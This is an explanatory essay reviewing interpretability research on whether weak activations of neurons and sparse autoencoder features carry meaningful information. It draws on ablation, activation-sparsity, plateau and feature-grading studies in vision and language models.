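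A better test would show participants nine pictures that activate a neuron at, say, 10% to 15% of its maximum, then ask them to pick the better match from two new pictures, one from the same activation band and one that doesn't activate the neuron at all. Participants wouldn't have to name what the pictures share, so the test could detect a property that has no obvious name. A computer could run the same test on many more neurons. Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann's group has since replaced the human judges with a measure of visual similarity, and that its results correlate with people's. But if only one picture in twenty from the band shared a property, nine examples would often include none of those pictures, and both people and computers could miss the property.

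## Whether the network uses its weak activations

A weak activation nearly always changes the output slightly, but interference can do that too. To tell whether the network uses its weak activations, we need to know how much of a neuron's total effect comes from them and whether the network does worse without them.

### Weighting activations by their size

If we simply count firings, weak activations dominate. The Circuits team thought this might give a misleading picture of the curve detector 3b:379, so they also weighted each activation by its size. A neuron's expected value is its average activation over all inputs:

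expected value = Σ (activation × probability of that activation)

Each activation band contributes part of this sum. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for 10% of inputs, 10 for 0.5% of inputs, and zero for the rest. The weak activations contribute 0.1 to the expected value and the strong ones contribute 0.05, so strong activations make up about 5% of the firings but a third of the expected value.

The 55% share for curves and imperfect curves comes from combining each band's contribution with its hand labels. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Such misfires are hard to distinguish from interference, so even the most detailed case for partial matches does not rule out the interference view.

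Weighting activations by size reduces the share of weak ones less than one might expect. The table assumes that firing strengths follow an exponential distribution and that the largest is ten times the average, as expected in a sample of about 22,000 firings.

| Activations | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of the maximum | 63% | 26% |
| Below 20% of the maximum | 86% | 59% |

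With a million firings, the maximum would be about 14 times the average, and the shares of total activation would rise to 40% and 76%. In both cases, more than half of the neuron's expected value comes from activations that some studies treat as no response.

Expected value is only a rough guide to influence. The team noted that some layers pass on only the highest activation in each neighbourhood, which makes strong activations more important. A neuron that always output 5 would have a high expected value, but its activations would give later layers no information about the input. To measure influence, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

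### Removing one neuron at a time

Oikarinen and Weng did this in the ResNet-50 experiment mentioned earlier. For each neuron k and each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures x, they set the neuron to zero across the whole picture and measured the change in accuracy and in loss, a measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence. They defined the neuron's impact on the picture as

I(k, x) = (ΔAcc − ΔLoss) / 2

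Here ΔAcc is the accuracy with the neuron minus the accuracy without it, as a fraction of the total over all pictures, and ΔLoss is the same for the loss. A positive impact means that the neuron helped. They then ranked the pictures by the neuron's average activation and calculated Top Impact, the share of the total that comes from the top fraction β of pictures:

TI(k, β) = Σ |I(k, x)| over the top β of pictures ÷ Σ |I(k, x)| over all pictures

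If every picture contributed equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total. The table shows averages for all neurons, the first layer and layer 4. The final column is a calculation added for comparison, not a result from the study.

| Top pictures | All neurons | First layer | Layer 4 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
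| 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 85% |

Oikarinen and Weng emphasise that a description based on the top 15 pictures covers only about a quarter of one per cent of the neuron's effect. But 15 pictures are a tiny part of the dataset, and each has almost nine times the effect of the average picture and about 19 times the effect of a picture in the less active half. Strong activations have much larger effects, but there are too few of them to account for most of the total.

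The exponential column assumes that a neuron's average activations follow an exponential distribution and that each picture's effect is proportional to its activation. The top fraction β then accounts for β × (1 + ln(1/β)) of the total. This comes close to the figures for all neurons, so the rule that small activations have small effects could explain them. The match doesn't establish that the rule is correct, and it is partly a coincidence, because the overall figures are averages over layers that fit the formula less well. Layer 4 is more concentrated than the formula predicts, and the first layer is almost flat.

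The first layer's result is probably flat because the study ranks pictures by their average activation. An early neuron that detects edges fires strongly somewhere in almost every picture, so a picture with a low average can still contain many strong activations. Layer 4 is a better test because the classifier receives only each neuron's average over the picture. In that layer, the less active half of the pictures accounts for about 15% of the effect.

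### Harmful effects and the choice of zero

Top Impact counts helpful and harmful effects alike. Suppose a neuron improves the network's performance by 20 units on each of ten strongly activating pictures. On 1,000 other pictures, weak interference improves performance by one unit on half of them and worsens it by one unit on the rest. The weak activations account for 1,000 of the 1,200 units of impact, or 83%, but their effects cancel out. The impact formula gives each effect a sign, so the same calculation without absolute values would better test whether weak activations help.

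The choice of zero as the replacement value also affects the result. Zero is a natural choice for a neuron that is usually silent, but replacing a silent neuron's activation with zero changes nothing, so the test can't measure any information in the silence. For example, if a neuron responds to snow, its silence is evidence that there is no snow. If the replacement is the neuron's average activation instead, the measured effect depends on how far the activation is from that average.

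The choice of replacement value matters most for weak activations. Suppose again that the activations are exponential, and that the effect of replacing an activation is proportional to the size of the change. If the replacement is zero, the less active half of the inputs accounts for 15% of the total effect. If it is the average activation, that half accounts for 47%, because very weak activations are well below average. The share of the top 10% hardly changes, from 33% to 31%.

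The effect of changing an activation is also not always proportional to the size of the change. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a learned feature affected a model's performance much more than doubling the feature's activation, even though both change the activation by the same amount in opposite directions.

### Removing one activation band at a time

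La Rosa and colleagues came closer to testing weak activations separately. They masked each of their five clusters in turn and counted how often the network's prediction changed. The last two columns of the table are estimates for the idealised neuron with a million exponentially distributed firings.

| Masked cluster | Predictions changed | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
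| 1 (lowest) | 9.7% | 45% | 12% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 29% | 27% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 16% | 29% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 7% | 22% |
| 5 (highest) | 13.8% | 2% | 9% |

They reasoned that masking a band would never change a prediction if the network didn't use that band, and concluded that the full range of activations affects its decisions. The figures support this, even for the lowest cluster, where most labels were default lists of colours. But masking a band that is only interference can also change predictions, and the count of changed predictions includes those that went from wrong to right.

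La Rosa and colleagues don't say whether they masked a band in one neuron at a time or in all neurons at once. The second seems more likely, because the last layer of ResNet18 has 512 neurons and masking a band in only one would probably not change 9.7% of the predictions. If so, the 9.7% is the combined effect of a very large number of weak activations.

The experiment also doesn't control for how much activation each mask removed. If the estimates of those amounts are roughly right, masking the lowest cluster removed slightly more activation than masking the highest but changed fewer predictions. Masking the middle clusters removed two or three times as much as masking the highest and also changed fewer predictions. Strong activations would then have a larger effect per unit of activation, as well as a larger effect individually. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations, which all belong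 to the highest cluster, changed 12.9% of predictions, almost as many as masking the whole cluster.

The figures could also be similar because the network scores two kinds of place almost equally in about a tenth of the pictures, in which case nearly any disturbance could change those predictions. Masking a random sample of activations with the same total size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

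### Setting small activations to zero in language models

Engineers have run a similar experiment on language models to make them faster. If an activation is zero, the computer doesn't need to load the weights that would multiply it. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEAL, a method that sets small activations to zero throughout a model without retraining it. For each weight matrix, TEAL chooses a threshold so that a given share of the incoming activations falls below it in absolute value.

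These values include coordinates of the hidden state as well as neuron activations, so the results are not only about neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the distribution of values inside the neuron layers fell off roughly exponentially on both sides of zero. The second and third columns of the table assume this shape for all values. The task score is the average over six tests, including general knowledge and school mathematics.

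| Values set to zero | Share of total size removed | Share of total squared size removed | Perplexity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 5.87 | 68.1 |
| 25% | 3% | 0.3% | 5.94 | 67.7 |
| 40% | 9% | 1.5% | 6.21 | 66.2 |
| 50% | 15% | 3.3% | 6.67 | 63.4 |
| 65% | 28% | 9.0% | 9.06 | 52.6 |

Removing the smallest quarter of the model's activations hardly affects it, but removing the smallest 65% damages it badly. Some models tolerate more. When Liu and colleagues set half of the activations in Llama-2-70B to zero, its task score fell only from 72.7 to 72.0.

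Unlike Top Impact, these measures show whether values help or harm the model. Perplexity rose in all six models even with 25% of values removed, although in Llama-2-7B it rose only from 5.07 to 5.09. It should have fallen if the small values were mostly harmful interference. Either the smallest values help slightly on balance, or later layers have adjusted to their presence. Training the model further without them could help distinguish these explanations, because a full recovery in performance would mean the model did not need those values.

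The results also suggest that strong activations matter more than their share of the total activation. In Llama-3-8B, the average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose by 0.01, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.43 at the four settings. Up to 50%, the rise is almost exactly proportional to the squared size removed in the table. The other models fit less closely, but we would expect this kind of pattern if small disturbances helped about as often as they harmed, because those effects would cancel out on average and leave an increase in loss that grows with the square of the disturbance. In the exponential neuron with a maximum ten times its average, activations below 20% of the maximum make up 59% of the total activation but only 32% of the total squared activation.

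TEAL's success at 50% is less relevant to the weak activations of neurons than it seems, because the smallest half of the values covers a much narrower range than most studies of neurons would call weak. In the idealised neuron with a million firings, half of all firings are below 5% of the maximum, and 65% are below 8%.

CATS, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison, gives some idea of what happens when larger activations are removed. It removes values only in the neuron layers. Setting 56% of the neuron activations in Llama-2-7B to zero raised perplexity from 5.07 to 5.52, and setting 90% to zero raised it to 43.8. If the activations were exponentially distributed, the smallest 90% would be those below about 16% of the maximum, so this is some evidence that a model needs at least some of the activations in that range. But each activation in these models is the product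 of two numbers, and CATS removes an activation when one of them, called the gate, is small. Some of the removed activations may have been large because the other number was large.

Size is also an imperfect guide to importance. Liu and colleagues point out that a small activation can have a large effect if the weights that multiply it are large. *Prox* (2026) describes a newer method that uses an estimate of each activation's importance. It did about as well as TEAL when both removed 40% of activations, but at 60% and 70% it gave lower perplexity on at least nine of ten models. This would make sense if some small activations were worth keeping and some larger ones were not.

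Position in the text matters too. Language models attend unusually strongly to the first few tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that removing small values there did much more damage. They therefore left the first half of each text intact when measuring perplexity, although sparing only the first few tokens gave nearly the same result. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) argues that exempting some tokens can make TEAL look less harmful than it is, and removes values at every position in its own comparison.

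Whether the network uses its weak activations may also depend on the task. *Prox* (Szatkowski et al., 2026) found that Gemma-3-12B kept about 99% of its average accuracy on standard tests when 79% of its activations were zero. But removing activations raised the same model's perplexity considerably. Perhaps a model can often choose the right answer without its weak activations but needs them to predict exactly how likely each word is.

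### Activation plateaus

Another set of experiments measures how much disturbance a model tolerates. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 model near its input, at the last token of a short text. They rotated this vector towards a random direction while keeping its length the same. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started instead from random hidden states that did not come from any text, the predictions began to change immediately.

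A rotation of 40 degrees moves the hidden state by about two-thirds of its own length. Removing a single neuron's weak activation would usually move it far less, so we would expect the output to barely change.

The plateaus may occur because the model corrects errors caused by interference. The researchers suppose that a real hidden state contains around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. This model's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so a random direction typically overlaps with any one feature by about 1/√768, or 0.04. A 40-degree rotation then changes each feature by only about 2% of the hidden state's length. If later neurons have thresholds above this level, they will remove most of the disturbance, as the threshold in the five-feature toy network removed interference from a single neighbour.

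If this is correct, the model should be more sensitive to a change in one feature than to an equally large change spread over several. Heimersheim and Mendel did find that the plateau was shorter toward other real hidden states than in random directions, but Heimersheim later said the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, made a more careful test in six language models. They estimated the directions of features from pairs of texts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Then they rotated hidden states towards one feature, another feature, or a mixture of the two, and recorded how far they had to go before the output changed by a set amount. They modelled the response to a disturbance as depending on

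w₁|d₁|^p + w₂|d₂|^p

where d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of the disturbance along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single feature does. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger. The median p was 2.30 for the estimated features and 2.02 for random directions.

The difference is consistent but small. If the model is equally sensitive to two features, an even mixture of the two must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a single feature to have the same effect. With p at 2.3, the mixture must be only 5% larger. In a toy network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4, so the mixture must be 12% to 15% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that errors in their estimated directions make p too low in real models. That seems plausible, but it leaves the true strength of the error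 correction unknown.

Plateaus could also come from a more general robustness, in which later layers push unusual hidden states back towards the natural ones that real text produces. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence of this in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved the hidden state along a circle through two natural states and measured how quickly the output of a few layers changed. It changed slowly near each natural state and quickly between them, so the layers seem to reduce small differences and enlarge big ones. They generally found no zone of rapid change between artificial states with similar statistics.

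In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed the hidden state produced by one text into that produced by another. Along the way, hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates changed sign, but the output typically changed sharply only once. A gate passes through zero when it changes sign, so many neurons must have been weakly active for part of the way without much effect on the output. Untrained models did not have these stable regions, where the output barely changes, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with training and in larger models.

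Even so, plateaus are not evidence that a model could lose all its weak activations without harm. Most of these experiments disturb the hidden state in random directions at a single position. Removing every weak activation isn't random, and if many of them together represent a feature, the model would lose all its evidence for that feature at once.

### How small effects add up

Suppose a model scores the right answer 1.0 higher than the wrong one. Its strong activations alone would put the wrong answer ahead by 0.5, but 1,000 weak activations each shift the margin by 0.0015 towards the right one, for a total of 1.5. Removing any one weak activation leaves a margin of 0.9985, so the answer stays the same, but removing all of them makes the answer wrong. A researcher who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that all 1,000 were dispensable.

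Now suppose the strong activations alone favour the right answer by 1.0, and the 1,000 weak ones are interference that pushes in random directions. Most of their effects cancel, leaving a typical total of √1,000 × 0.0015, or about 0.05, so removing all of them hardly matters. Each weak activation has the same effect as in the first example, so researchers can distinguish the two cases only by removing many activations together.

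The damage from CATS and from TEAL's higher settings fits the first case better than the second, but it could have another cause. Setting most activations to zero produces hidden states unlike any in training, and the model may perform badly on them even if the missing activations carried no information. NeuronLens interventions have the same problem.

A better test would replace each weak activation with another weak activation of the same neuron, taken from an unrelated input. This would preserve the usual number and strength of weak activations but remove their information about the current input. If performance stayed the same, the network was not using that information. If performance fell about as much as when the activations were set to zero, the network probably was using it. Repeating the test with higher cutoffs for what counts as weak would show how strong a neuron's activations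 have to be before the network relies on them.

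## Whether weak activations are clearer in sparse autoencoders than in neurons

The features that sparse autoencoders learn are much clearer than neurons, but they too usually become less clear as their activations weaken. Weak activations may therefore be hard to interpret not only because neurons are the wrong units to look at. If a network stores each feature in a direction that involves many neurons, the output of any one neuron is a mixture. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing, so a learned feature should ideally respond to the same thing at every level of activation.

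### An Arabic feature in a small language model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The autoencoder they studied most had 4,096 learned features, one of which responds to Arabic script. This feature makes a good test because a computer can recognise Arabic characters, so nobody has to judge what a text is about. The researchers measured the feature's specificity, the share of its activations that occur on Arabic script.

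Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature are Arabic script, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5.

By this measure, three-quarters of the weakest activations are false positives, but they are still informative. The odds that a random token is Arabic are about 1 to 770. When the feature is barely active, the odds rise to 1 to 3, about 250 times higher. A weak activation can therefore be strong evidence for a property even when the property is probably absent.

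Some of the false alarms may be mistakes in the test. The researchers' test for a DNA feature looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In the examples they displayed, the feature was right in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the test. The test missed sequences containing spaces, for instance. The feature also fired on characters just before the sequence in "5'-TCT", which indicate that DNA follows but are not part of it. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting what followed.

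Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of the language model from a different random start and found a matching Arabic feature that was more specific than the first at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the first feature's imprecision was therefore avoidable. But the second feature came from a new model and a new autoencoder, so either could account for the improvement.

### How neurons compare

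The Arabic feature's direction has a coefficient of at least 0.1, positive or negative, on 27 neurons. The neuron that tracks the feature best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activations. The researchers searched every neuron's top 20 examples and found only one Arabic example. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would probably never notice that the model detects Arabic.

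This seems a good reason not to dismiss a neuron's puzzling activations as noise, since later layers can combine many of them.

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and learned features across their whole activation range by dividing each range into 11 equal intervals. One of the researchers scored examples from 412 intervals, taken from 162 neurons and learned features, without knowing which were which. Scores above 8 meant the examples were quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the learned features' intervals and 0 for the neurons', meaning the scorer could not guess what a typical neuron represented. Among the learned features, examples from higher intervals fitted the feature's overall interpretation better than examples from lower ones.

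The researchers suggest that a learned feature may point in a slightly wrong direction. Suppose it is tilted by an angle θ from the true feature towards an unrelated one at right angles to it. Its activation is then proportional to cos θ when only the true feature is present and to sin θ when only the unrelated one is. The unrelated feature therefore produces tan θ times the normal activation, which is 9% for an error of 5 degrees and 27% for an error of 15 degrees. Such a feature would look polysemantic only at weak activations.

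Some sparse autoencoder features respond to the same thing whether they activate weakly or strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one that activates only on apostrophes. The coordinate of the model's hidden state that best represents apostrophes, however, responds to different things at different activation levels. This kind of check works only for features that respond to a few specific tokens, and the apostrophe feature misses some apostrophes.

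### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million learned features. Many of these represent ideas that a computer can't recognise from the characters alone, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each feature they tested:

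- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part far from the activating text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the activating text, or related to text nearby.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" graded four features in detail, chosen because they were easy to describe. Strong activations of each feature matched its description well, and weak ones matched it less well. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

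Templeton and colleagues offer five possible explanations:

- Confidence: the strength of the activation represents how sure the model is that the concept is present.
- Related cases: the feature responds most strongly to central examples and weakly to similar things.
- Imperfect dictionary: the autoencoder has not separated the model's features cleanly.
- Interference: overlapping directions make it hard for the model itself to activate the feature on exactly the right texts.
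- Wrong description: the feature represents something slightly different from what the researchers think, and the difference shows mainly at low activations.

The grades help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. A text about another San Francisco landmark should get at least a 1, so related cases can't explain activations with a grade of 0 unless the grader missed the connection. If the model were unsure whether a text was about the bridge, the text would probably contain some hint, such as a mention of a bridge or the city. A grade of 0 is therefore better evidence for the last three explanations.

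But a grader could easily miss the connection between a feature's weak and strong activations. The feature for transit infrastructure responds strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues treat this as a generalisation of the main idea, since both involve passing through something, but a stricter reader might call the instructions irrelevant.

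Training several autoencoders on the same model could help show whether irrelevant activations come from an imperfect dictionary or from interference in the model. If these activations changed from one autoencoder to the next, the dictionary would be the more likely cause.

### Aizi's objection

Shortly after this work came out, Robert Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected to naming the feature after the bridge. Claude 3 Opus had graded the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. Aizi roughly estimated, by eye from the published graph, that fewer than 10% of the activations, and perhaps as few as 1%, were strong enough for the name to fit.

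The objection matters most to anyone who wants to use a learned feature as an alarm. Templeton and colleagues also found a feature for errors in computer code. Aizi pointed out that shutting down an AI system whenever this feature fired would cause too many false alarms, while a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

As with neurons, counting activations makes the problem look worse than weighting them by size does. If 95% of a feature's activations are at 5% of its maximum and the other 5% are at 60%, the weak ones make up 95% of the count but only about 61% of the total activation.

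| Measure | Share from weak activations |
|---|---|
| Number of activations | 95% |
| Total activation | 61% |
| Total squared activation | 12% |

The last row is relevant to another of Templeton and colleagues' findings, that rounding small activations to zero could improve specificity without substantially increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They expected very weak activations to mean little anyway. But reconstruction error depends on squared differences, so removing weak activations would barely change it even if they carried information. The autoencoders also left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained, and a small addition to such a large error is easy to overlook.

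Aizi suggested interpreting each learned feature as if it switched on only at about half its maximum, which would make the names fit much better. But the model has no such cutoff, so later layers still receive the weak values. Suppose the features for "Golden Gate Bridge" and "positive sentiment" each have a maximum activation of 1, and a later feature fires when their activations add up to more than 0.5. Activations of 0.2 and 0.4 would make it fire, but a researcher who had rounded both to zero would see no cause.

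Templeton and colleagues' best-known experiment can't settle whether weak activations matter. When they fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence of what the feature's direction does, but at a strength that never occurs naturally. If the effect is proportional to the activation, a weak activation on an unrelated text pushes the model's output slightly towards the bridge. Bricken and colleagues make a strong case that effects are nearly proportional in their one-layer model, but say there is no conclusive argument that this holds in larger models.

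### Accuracy in each tenth of the activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common, without asking anyone to describe it. They showed a judge five short passages, four of which activated the same learned feature, and asked for the odd one out. Those four always came from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

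The features came from autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. These TopK autoencoders keep the 32 largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features and averaged 65% accuracy, with 78% in the highest deciles. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. A language model's accuracy on the task was also lower for weaker activations but stayed well above chance in every decile.

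For an exponential distribution with a million activations, nine of the ten deciles lie below about 17% of the maximum. If the activations of learned features are distributed at all similarly, the 65% result mostly concerns weak activations, and it suggests that these often share something recognisable. But TopK had already removed many of the weakest values, so the lowest decile may not include the kind of activation that dominated the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

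Paulo and Belrose also sorted the features by accuracy. The best group stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles, while the others dropped sharply. The sorting partly explains this, because a feature needs high accuracy in most deciles to get a high average. Still, since such features exist, weak activations can't always be noise.

In a second version of the task, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the odd passage 51% of the time when it came from the lowest decile and the other four came from the highest. When the four came from a low decile, the model essentially never did better than chance (20%), and it found a highly activating passage among them only about 13% of the time. These results don't fit a feature that is simply present or absent, because every decile would then look alike and accuracy would be close to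 20% throughout. They also don't fit a feature that represents a quantity, because distant deciles should then be easy to tell apart whichever one the odd passage came from.

This asymmetry is evidence against features having a second function at low activations. If a feature responded strongly to bridges and weakly to recipes, a bridge would stand out among four recipes. More likely, the weakly activating passages are a loose collection, and the strongly activating passage is the clearest example of what they partly share, so the judge picks one of the others as the odd one out. But the figures are averages over many features, so a few could still have a second function.

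### Forcing every activation to 0 or 1

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to eliminate weak activations. They describe a learned feature in SmolLM2 that fires inside the documentation of Python code in the top seven deciles of its range, but also fires in various texts unrelated to code in the bottom three. They suspected that autoencoders hide uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each activation.

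The example is less discouraging than it sounds. If the sample contained a million exponentially distributed activations, the bottom three deciles would end at about 3% of the maximum. The feature would then be coherent over nearly all of what most studies call its weak range.

Most of their experiments used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rewriting the same activations. The binary version works in three steps:

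1. Calculate every learned feature's activation for a token and keep only the largest ones, usually 32.
2. Replace each of these with 1 if it is positive, and set everything else to 0.
3. Predict the layer's output by adding up the directions of the features that are on.

The method could plausibly make features clearer because it penalizes mistakes more heavily. If a feature's direction has length 1, firing at 0.05 on an unrelated text adds about 0.0025 to the squared error, while firing at 1 adds 1, or 400 times as much. Training should therefore discourage the feature from firing unless it is clearly useful. The drawback is that a faint instance of the property must count either fully or not at all.

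To compare the two versions, Quirke and colleagues had a language model describe 400 features from 40 activating passages each. The model then used each description to separate activating passages from random ones. It judged whole passages in one test, called detection, and a highlighted token in another, called fuzzing. The researchers report F1 scores.

In the small SmolLM2 model, the binary features scored as well as or better than the ordinary ones on fuzzing in every layer Quirke and colleagues tested. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the layer's output less accurately, and using them in place of the layer made the model's predictions worse than using the ordinary ones did. Some binary features also fired very often. In one layer, the most active fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. These very active features were mostly uninterpretable.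 When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fired, the ordinary features often did better.

### Whether polysemanticity moves elsewhere

From this, Quirke and colleagues inferred that the information in weak activations had moved into features that fire constantly. They suspect that polysemanticity can't be removed from a network's activations, only moved around, though they say they can't prove it.

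A few features can dominate the weighted score, because a feature that fires on half of all tokens gets the same weight as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. Suppose ordinary binary features score 0.85 and features that fire on half of all tokens score 0.40. With 32 features active per token, only about 21 of these frequent features would bring the weighted average down to 0.70. The score might therefore drop because a few features had gone wrong, even if thousands of others had become clearer.

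A larger model with 1.7 billion parameters also gave a different result.

| F1 score in the larger model | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary features scored higher than the ordinary ones even after weighting. On fuzzing, weighting lowered the ordinary features' score more than the binary features' score. Quirke and colleagues trained each version only once on this model, so the result could be partly luck, but it doesn't fit the claim that removing weak activations gains nothing overall.

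The constantly firing features could also have a simpler cause. Suppose a layer represents some quantity, such as position in a sentence, on a scale from 0 to 7. An ordinary feature can represent the value by how strongly it fires. It takes at least three binary features to do the same, worth 4, 2 and 1, as in binary numbers. If all eight values are equally common, each of the three fires half of the time. The one worth 1 fires for 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the texts that activate it would look randomly chosen. A description of it would score badly even though the network was representing a single, clear quantity. Quirke and colleagues say that some concepts are best expressed as continuous values.

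A more direct test of their inference would check whether the constantly firing features switch on for the same tokens that weakly activate features in the ordinary transcoder. If polysemanticity had moved, the two should match. The researchers did test whether uninterpretable features matter, by sorting the binary features into groups by interpretability, with about the same number of firings in each, and removing one group at a time. Removing each group had a similar effect on the model's predictions, except for two very interpretable groups, which had a larger effect. The uninterpretable features therefore seem to carry something the model needs, but this would be true under either explanation.

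A calculation by Bricken and colleagues supports a weaker version of the inference, that polysemanticity doesn't depend on weak activations. They imagined four equally common features, each predicting a different next token, and a network with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The network therefore predicts better with a polysemantic neuron, even though it has no weak activations.

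The interpretability scores for both versions can also be too high, because the test uses random passages as counterexamples. One binary feature got perfect scores with a description about the verb "search", but it failed to fire on several uses of that word. Few random passages mention searching, so the test missed these failures.

### Autoencoders with a minimum threshold

JumpReLU autoencoders remove activations below a threshold and leave stronger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6, inputs of 0.7 and 1.0 stay at 0.7 and 1.0, whereas an ordinary neuron would subtract the threshold and output 0.1 and 0.4. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists JumpReLU as one of several responses to problems with the original sparse autoencoder.

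The earlier example of a detector for a rare feature, with typical interference of 0.2, shows roughly how much a threshold can improve specificity.

| Threshold | Activations that are correct | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 16% |

A learned feature can therefore look clear across its whole range because the autoencoder has discarded the unclear values. This makes the feature easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the discarded values were noise.

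Judging by the figures given earlier, Gemma-3-27B doesn't seem to have a natural gap between weak and strong activations, which would have made a threshold easier to defend. If activations became exponentially rarer above the threshold, with the median reported earlier, about 10% of them would be within 10% of the threshold. This is close to the actual 11.6%. The thresholds therefore seem to cut through a smooth range of activations, at least on average, and some of the values just below them probably resemble those just above.

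### Comparing whole distributions

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with the models they were trained on. They used the same kinds of labelled text as NeuronLens, and some of them worked on both studies. For each unit, they measured how much the distribution of activations differed between classes. Their separability score, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

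The table shows average scores for Gemma-2-2B, another Google language model, and for two autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 learned features.

| Dataset | Model itself | Smaller autoencoder | Larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| AG-News | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBPedia | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

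The autoencoders separate the classes better on every dataset, but much overlap remains. On parts of speech, about 38% of the model's most active units were the same for all four classes, and in the smaller autoencoder the share was still about 18%.

Rarely active features may inflate the autoencoders' scores. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if all its activations come from one class. An autoencoder feature that fires only once in the sample meets this condition automatically. One that fires twice, on texts drawn at random from four equally common classes, meets it a quarter of the time. The model's own units are active on nearly every text, so they don't get this advantage. Shuffling the class labels and recalculating the scores would show how much of the improvement comes from rarity alone.

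The researchers also tested whether separability helps remove a concept from a model. Their method reduces each activation according to the probability that it came from the target class. For example, if an activation of 2 is three times as common for sports stories as for each of three other classes, the probability that it came from a sports story is 3/6, so the method halves it. The method removed the target concept more selectively from the autoencoders than from the model itself in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting whole units to zero was more selective in the autoencoders in only 19 of 40. The strength of a learned feature's activation therefore seems to carry information about the text's class, beyond whether the feature is active.

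None of these scores measures weak activations separately, and the model's own units are coordinates of its hidden state rather than neurons with a ReLU. The results also depend on the labels. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) identifies the need for outside labels as the main limitation of this kind of score. For example, a feature that responded strongly to football and weakly to chess would count as perfectly separate if the dataset labeled both as sports.

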